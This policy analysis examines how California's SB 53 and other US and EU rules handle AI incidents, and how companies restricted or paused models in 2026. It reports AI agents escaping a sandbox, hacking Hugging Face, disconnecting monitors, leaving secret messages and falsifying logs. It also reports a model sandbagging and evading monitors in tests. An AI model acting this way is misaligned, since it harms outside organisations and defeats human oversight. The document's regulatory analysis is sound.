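Developers also help decide when they have to disclose risks. A large frontier developer must publish its risk summaries with each new or "substantially modified" model, and its own framework explains how it decides whether a change is substantial. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case from February 2026, when Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3. The mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson told the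 Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, that Deep Think ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, explains the reasoning behind this design. AI changes so fast that detailed rules could lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management, and relies on public bodies to check their claims. But SB 53 requires no outside audit, and Ziosi thinks California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and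 ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

### Which incidents developers must report

A critical safety incident is any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
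4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the second kind requires harm on the scale of the figures in the statute. If an escaped model shut down a hospital's equipment and injured one patient, the developer would have to report it, even if the injury was minor. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it still depends on the definition of catastrophe, because the deception has to show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

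Even with these lower thresholds, the law may not have covered the best-known incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. There were no known injuries, and nothing suggests property damage near $1 billion, so the incident doesn't fit the first three categories.

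The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so the exclusion does not cover that evaluation, although KQED reported that it did.

The fourth category may therefore still apply. In a letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states cited press reports that one agent had left notes explaining how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. If a model deceived OpenAI in this way and thereby showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, and that a model's search for test answers is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties.

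The Assembly committee noted that the September amendments narrowed this part of the bill by limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considered the outcome a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

OpenAI also wants a broader law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack and includes no casualty figure.

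The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer with poor monitoring will discover and report fewer incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later.

Reporting under the EU's Code of Practice depends less on whether anyone was injured. Kodama and Chen list reporting deadlines of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach that hurt nobody could therefore be reportable in the EU but not in California.

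### How a company's own words become binding

SB 53's strongest hold over a developer's conduct comes from the developer's own framework. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. California can fine a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework.
2. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, but not what the developer must promise about them.
3. The developer chooses which of its documents to publish as that framework.
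4. Therefore the statutory definition fixes the scope of the promise, and the company's wording fixes its content.

Under the voluntary system, states couldn't fine a developer for breaking its own safety rules, but now they can if the rule is in the developer's legal framework. In August 2025, xAI published a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. No state penalty applied in 2025, but the same release in 2026 could have led to a fine if the limit was in xAI's legal framework.

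The second premise follows from the text, but the third is open to challenge. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its function, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both seem to fit this definition. The Attorney General could argue that either document is a framework under the law, whatever the company calls it, and that the company's promises in it are binding.

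The companies could reply that the law requires a large developer to publish "a" framework and penalises it for breaking "its own", which suggests a single document. A company that has clearly identified that document could also say it had no fair warning that the state would enforce another. This reply is probably the stronger argument, but no court is known to have decided the question.

A developer can also change what it promised. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't require a good justification, so a developer can weaken a promise and then comply with the weaker version.

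### Whether other rules reach the voluntary documents

The ban on misleading statements covers more than the framework the law requires, because its first part applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. Suppose OpenAI still promised on its website to halt development at the Critical level but secretly kept developing a Critical model. The Attorney General could call the promise a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, even though it is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework.

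This limits the central argument but doesn't refute it. The ban requires a company to be honest about its voluntary promises, but not to keep making them. If OpenAI had openly withdrawn the promise first, it would have made no false statement. In February 2026, Anthropic openly dropped its implied promise to pause, so the state has little to object to under the ban.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades someone's control, so a company that misled the public about its safeguards against human hackers might not have made a statement about catastrophic risk.

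General consumer-protection law has no such limit. The legislature wrote that SB 53's duties add to those in other laws and don't restrict existing remedies. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance rules concern interference with rights that many people share.

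The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws in its caption, but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, and failed to comply with its own internal policies. If a court accepts this, a company's voluntary safety promises could have legal consequences regardless of the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

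The remedies differ as well. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so it would take 400 violations to equal one maximum fine under SB 53. But courts have some freedom in counting violations. If a court counted one for each of 100,000 users who relied on a misleading promise, the total would be $250 million per defendant. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, while the state's suit also seeks court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Those orders could change how the company tests its models.

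The suit rests on allegations that OpenAI disputes. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the company said it was working on misaligned model behaviour and that the case targeted a problem facing "every major AI lab". Consumer law also shares a weakness with SB 53, since a company that promises less gives the state fewer statements to call misleading. The nuisance claim avoids that problem because it concerns what OpenAI did, though it is a much less familiar use of the law.

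Like California, other states are looking to older laws. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August said it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. None of them is from a state with a frontier AI law in this comparison. They asked OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it was doing so safely.

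### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It also said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

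According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity also required protections against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only for a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded from proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. OpenAI said it was confident it was complying with SB 53.

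Critics rejected both parts of the defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy because its previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

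The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, including laws on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty case over the release is publicly known.

The allegation depends on which document was OpenAI's legal framework at the time. Nolan treats the Preparedness Framework as binding, which is probably right. Large developers had needed a published framework since 1 January, but OpenAI didn't publish its Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May. If the Preparedness Framework wasn't its legal framework before then, OpenAI would have needed to point to another document that was. OpenAI's reported defence also concerned what the Preparedness Framework meant, not whether the law applied to it.

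The good-faith exception could protect OpenAI from a claim that its statement about activating safeguards was misleading, especially since the safety report discussed the disputed rule. But the exception applies only to statements, not to the duty to comply with the framework. If a court found that the framework clearly required the missing safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't would not be a defence under the law's text.

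The same accusation would be harder to make about a model released now. OpenAI's compliance framework doesn't tie particular safeguards to its tiers, so OpenAI has no equally specific promise to break. The change of document doesn't excuse any earlier violation, but it shows how much the third premise matters in practice.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The possible fine was small. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was in the Assembly. They did not say whether each model, day or missing safeguard would count as a separate violation.

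### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois restore two measures that California dropped, a 72-hour reporting deadline and annual outside audits. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) lists both among the stricter parts of SB 1047 that were left out of SB 53. An earlier version of SB 53 included independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them.

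From 1 January 2027, New York will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. If a developer discovered a reportable injury on 1 March, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. A national company will probably meet the earlier deadline, so New York's rule could in practice set the timing everywhere. Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as otherwise quite similar to California's law, which suggests that it will bring earlier reports but few new kinds of incident.

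They also note that New York requires more detail in a developer's framework, which could matter more than the deadline because a specific promise is easier to enforce than a vague one. The amended law sets maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. ZwillGen reports that legislators first proposed $10 million and $30 million.

According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could have checked whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the required safeguards, which outsiders had to work out from a safety report.

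But audits can't make a weak framework stronger. Gallagher predicts that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its compliance framework because, in the Midas Project's view, Anthropic designed that document to be easy to follow. Gallagher proposes that an independent body write the standards, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board does for US company accounts. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher quotes, considers the lack of prescribed standards a strength of SB 53 because the technology is changing too quickly for legislators to define good ones.

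### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no penalty case under SB 53 was publicly known, but this doesn't prove that every developer has complied. Incident reports are confidential, the Attorney General doesn't discuss possible investigations, and the state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports aren't due until January 2027.

California has been more active under its other laws. In September, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said the department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. The lawsuit came less than seven weeks after the subpoena.

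The suit suggests that the reporting rules can miss many incidents. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If none of the undisclosed incidents injured anyone or involved the kind of deception the law covers, OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report them. The state learned the total through an investigation, and it accuses OpenAI of still withholding the details.

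### Federal attempts to override the state laws

Congress could override much of this state law. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. It also lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it doesn't require reports to California. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would also be breaking state law.

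Attempts to pre-empt state AI laws began before SB 53 passed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. On 20 March 2026, the White House published recommendations for legislation that would override state AI laws. Gallagher objects that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks, independent verification or minimum standards.

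The pending FRONTIER Act would address part of that objection by replacing the state requirements with federal ones. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and by then the New York and Illinois laws will be in force.

This kind of pre-emption might not end the California suit. The bill targets state rules on catastrophic risk, while Bonta's case relies on laws that apply to any business. A developer could therefore no longer be bound by SB 53 and still have to defend its safety promises in state court.

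## What decided releases and pauses in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted, withdrew or paused AI models in 2026 because of what the models could do or had already done, while the US government acted on national security grounds. Nobody appears to have cited a number of casualties or a sum of money when making such a decision that year.

| Decision | Stated ground | Rule or document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
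| April: Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking ability | No hacking threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Limited release |
| 12 June: Commerce Department orders controls on two Anthropic models | National security | Unpublished export-control letter | Both models unavailable worldwide until 1 July |
| August: OpenAI announces a pause in some training | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible Critical rating | Preparedness Framework, for Astra only | Two-week pause; largest run on hold until 28 August |
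| 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra Critical | Hacking ability | Preparedness Framework | Release on 3 September with stronger safeguards |
| 20 September: OpenAI pauses training again | A research model gained limited internet access | None known | Pause until 1 October |

A severity definition with figures formally applied only to the release of Astra, and OpenAI didn't mention the figures when it announced that decision.

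### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at hacking. According to CSIS, it could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy can't have required the restriction on that ground, because the company had removed cyber operations from the policy two months earlier. The company's compliance framework still covered cyberattacks and might have applied.

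The White House reacted by briefly considering a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said such models might be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That standard would have been stricter than anything in the state laws, and it didn't depend on how many people a model might harm. President Trump's executive order in June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models.

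### The June export-control order

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign persons in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone.

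A fairly small problem led to the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

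The letter might mention a scale of harm, but the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared. Officials' public statements concerned who might get access to the models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches people or uses the government wants to exclude.

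Before the department lifted the controls, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. Customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The pending FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which depends on the bill's casualty and dollar figures. In June, the Commerce Department used existing law to take two models off the market without publicly making such a finding. A statutory definition could therefore restrain the government as well as companies, if officials couldn't use export controls instead.

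The government also influenced OpenAI without issuing an order. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the treatment of Anthropic showed what the government was prepared to do.

### Incidents with little measurable harm

The break-in at Hugging Face in July was one of several incidents in which AI agents accessed outside systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another company's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to a May incident in which agents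 took over a German website.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the company counted more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, according to KQED, and METR's investigation found that about 700 agents took part. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited and notes that nobody was physically injured. Even if the attack had cost $10 million, that would be 1% of SB 53's threshold for property damage and 0.005% of the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold.

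At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German incidents either. The public learned of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack because the company chose to disclose it.

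Snow's conclusion may have been premature, because SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developers doesn't require any injury. In July, Arnold and Llerena weren't sure that the models had deceived OpenAI, because public reports didn't say whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Deception became much easier to argue in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified parts of their activity logs.

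The same provision also requires that the incident revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered this the most difficult condition to meet, because the attack was so far removed from mass injury or enormous property damage. They also criticized the rule's design, because officials need information about an incident to judge whether it reveals a serious risk, but the law requires a report only if the incident has already revealed one. A company could avoid reporting an incident because nobody had investigated it well enough to understand what it meant.

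Because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI also controlled the outside investigation. The company limited the investigators to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity weeks earlier, in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

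The political response was much larger than the damage. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress stepped up work on a bill to require an AI "kill switch". Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

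This response can make sense even though the incidents did little damage. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions because the same mistake could kill hundreds of people next time. The Hugging Face attack similarly showed that OpenAI could lose control of capable agents without noticing for days, which a count of victims would not reflect.

### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission began asking questions without having to show that the incidents had caused a particular amount of harm. Its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August, sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

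Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the companies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. It could open proceedings that month or wait until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission finds violations, it can fine each company up to 3% of its annual sales.

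The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to these tests, a question that Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified as central in October. The act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

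The companies have a reasonable argument if "research" covers everything that happens before a model's release. But an experiment that breaks into another company's servers affects people other than the researchers, which is a good reason to read the exemption narrowly. Whether the exemption applies doesn't depend on how many people were hurt or how much money Hugging Face lost. If the companies win, even a test that caused a much larger disaster might fall outside this part of the law.

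### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had begun restricting its models before it knew that they had attacked Hugging Face. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, the company said it had paused internal access to a model designed for long tasks. The model had failed in new ways that existing tests hadn't caught.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

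The Preparedness Framework didn't clearly require this. It requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. OpenAI later described Astra as the first model to reach that level, but Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, was rated only High. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

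The framework more clearly influenced the restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating and was pausing any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It kept its largest planned training run on hold after the two-week pause ended. OpenAI gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the delay each caused.

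OpenAI also introduced a rule for pausing individual training runs and tests. Automated monitors look for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false, they must pause the run or test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Constantin reported that the model that attacked Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

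This rule may lead to more pauses than the Critical threshold does. It applies to any suspected breach of an important security boundary, whether or not anyone could be killed, and it should stop a dangerous run within about an hour of detection. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September after another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access, the company explained in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and now trains them without live internet access. The second pause suggests that the safeguards OpenAI added in August were not enough.

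### Astra's Critical rating and release

OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework more closely in its decision on Astra than in anything else it did that year. It used automated tests and expert assessments to decide whether the model had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws.

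Experts then tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new weaknesses in both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. None of this evidence required an estimate of how many people an attack might kill.

The framework's rule on halting development of Critical models had little effect because of the timing. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after adding new protections, and rated Astra Critical four days later. But the possibility of that rating had already slowed the work for several weeks.

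OpenAI used its severity definition when it decided to release the model. It concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", a test that in principle brings in the framework's casualty and dollar figures. OpenAI supported the conclusion with measurements of the model and its safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
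- Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in tests based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards.

The refusal figure means that about one in 12 of these attempts got past the model's own training. Other safeguards, including monitoring and limits on access, could still stop them. But OpenAI didn't estimate how often an attack would defeat every safeguard, or how likely such an attack was to cause severe harm. So someone could accept all of OpenAI's measurements and still disagree that the risk was low enough.

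OpenAI released the model on 3 September and initially let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

Some evidence pointed the other way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI gave more weight to other tests, in which Astra respected restrictions better. That may have been right, but the definition of severe harm doesn't cover how to weigh better behaviour against weaker monitoring.

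OpenAI's 2025 change to its release rule probably affected Astra more than the company's casualty figure did. The old rule would have required a score of Medium or below, but under the new rule Astra could be ready for release while still rated Critical.

### Frameworks, executive power or earlier choices

Voluntary frameworks best explain what happened to Astra. OpenAI had written down the threshold more than a year earlier, tested the model against it, and delayed work when the model seemed close. Such frameworks don't explain Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, and they only partly explain OpenAI's training pauses. In both cases the companies went beyond their written rules, which is encouraging for safety but makes their future behaviour harder to predict, because they could decide not to restrict the next model.

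The executive branch clearly caused the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead whenever AI raises serious national security concerns, and the June order supports their prediction. The government's influence on the companies' later decisions is less clear. OpenAI may have been more cautious with Astra because it had seen Anthropic lose access to its customers, though OpenAI didn't give this as a reason. Government influence can't explain Anthropic's original restriction of Mythos, because that came before the White House began considering reviews.

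Definitions of harm may instead have their main effect earlier, when companies decide which dangers to track and where to set thresholds. If OpenAI had not decided to track hacking, it would have had no Critical level for Astra to reach.

But the casualty and dollar figures seem to have influenced the choice of which dangers to track more than the choice of thresholds. OpenAI used almost the same hacking thresholds in its compliance framework as in its Preparedness Framework, although the compliance framework's figures for harm are far lower. If the Preparedness Framework had defined severe harm as 50 deaths, Astra would probably have received the same rating on the same day. If the definition had required millions of deaths, OpenAI might not have tracked hacking at all. It could still have held Astra back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but outsiders would have had no published threshold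 to judge the decision by.
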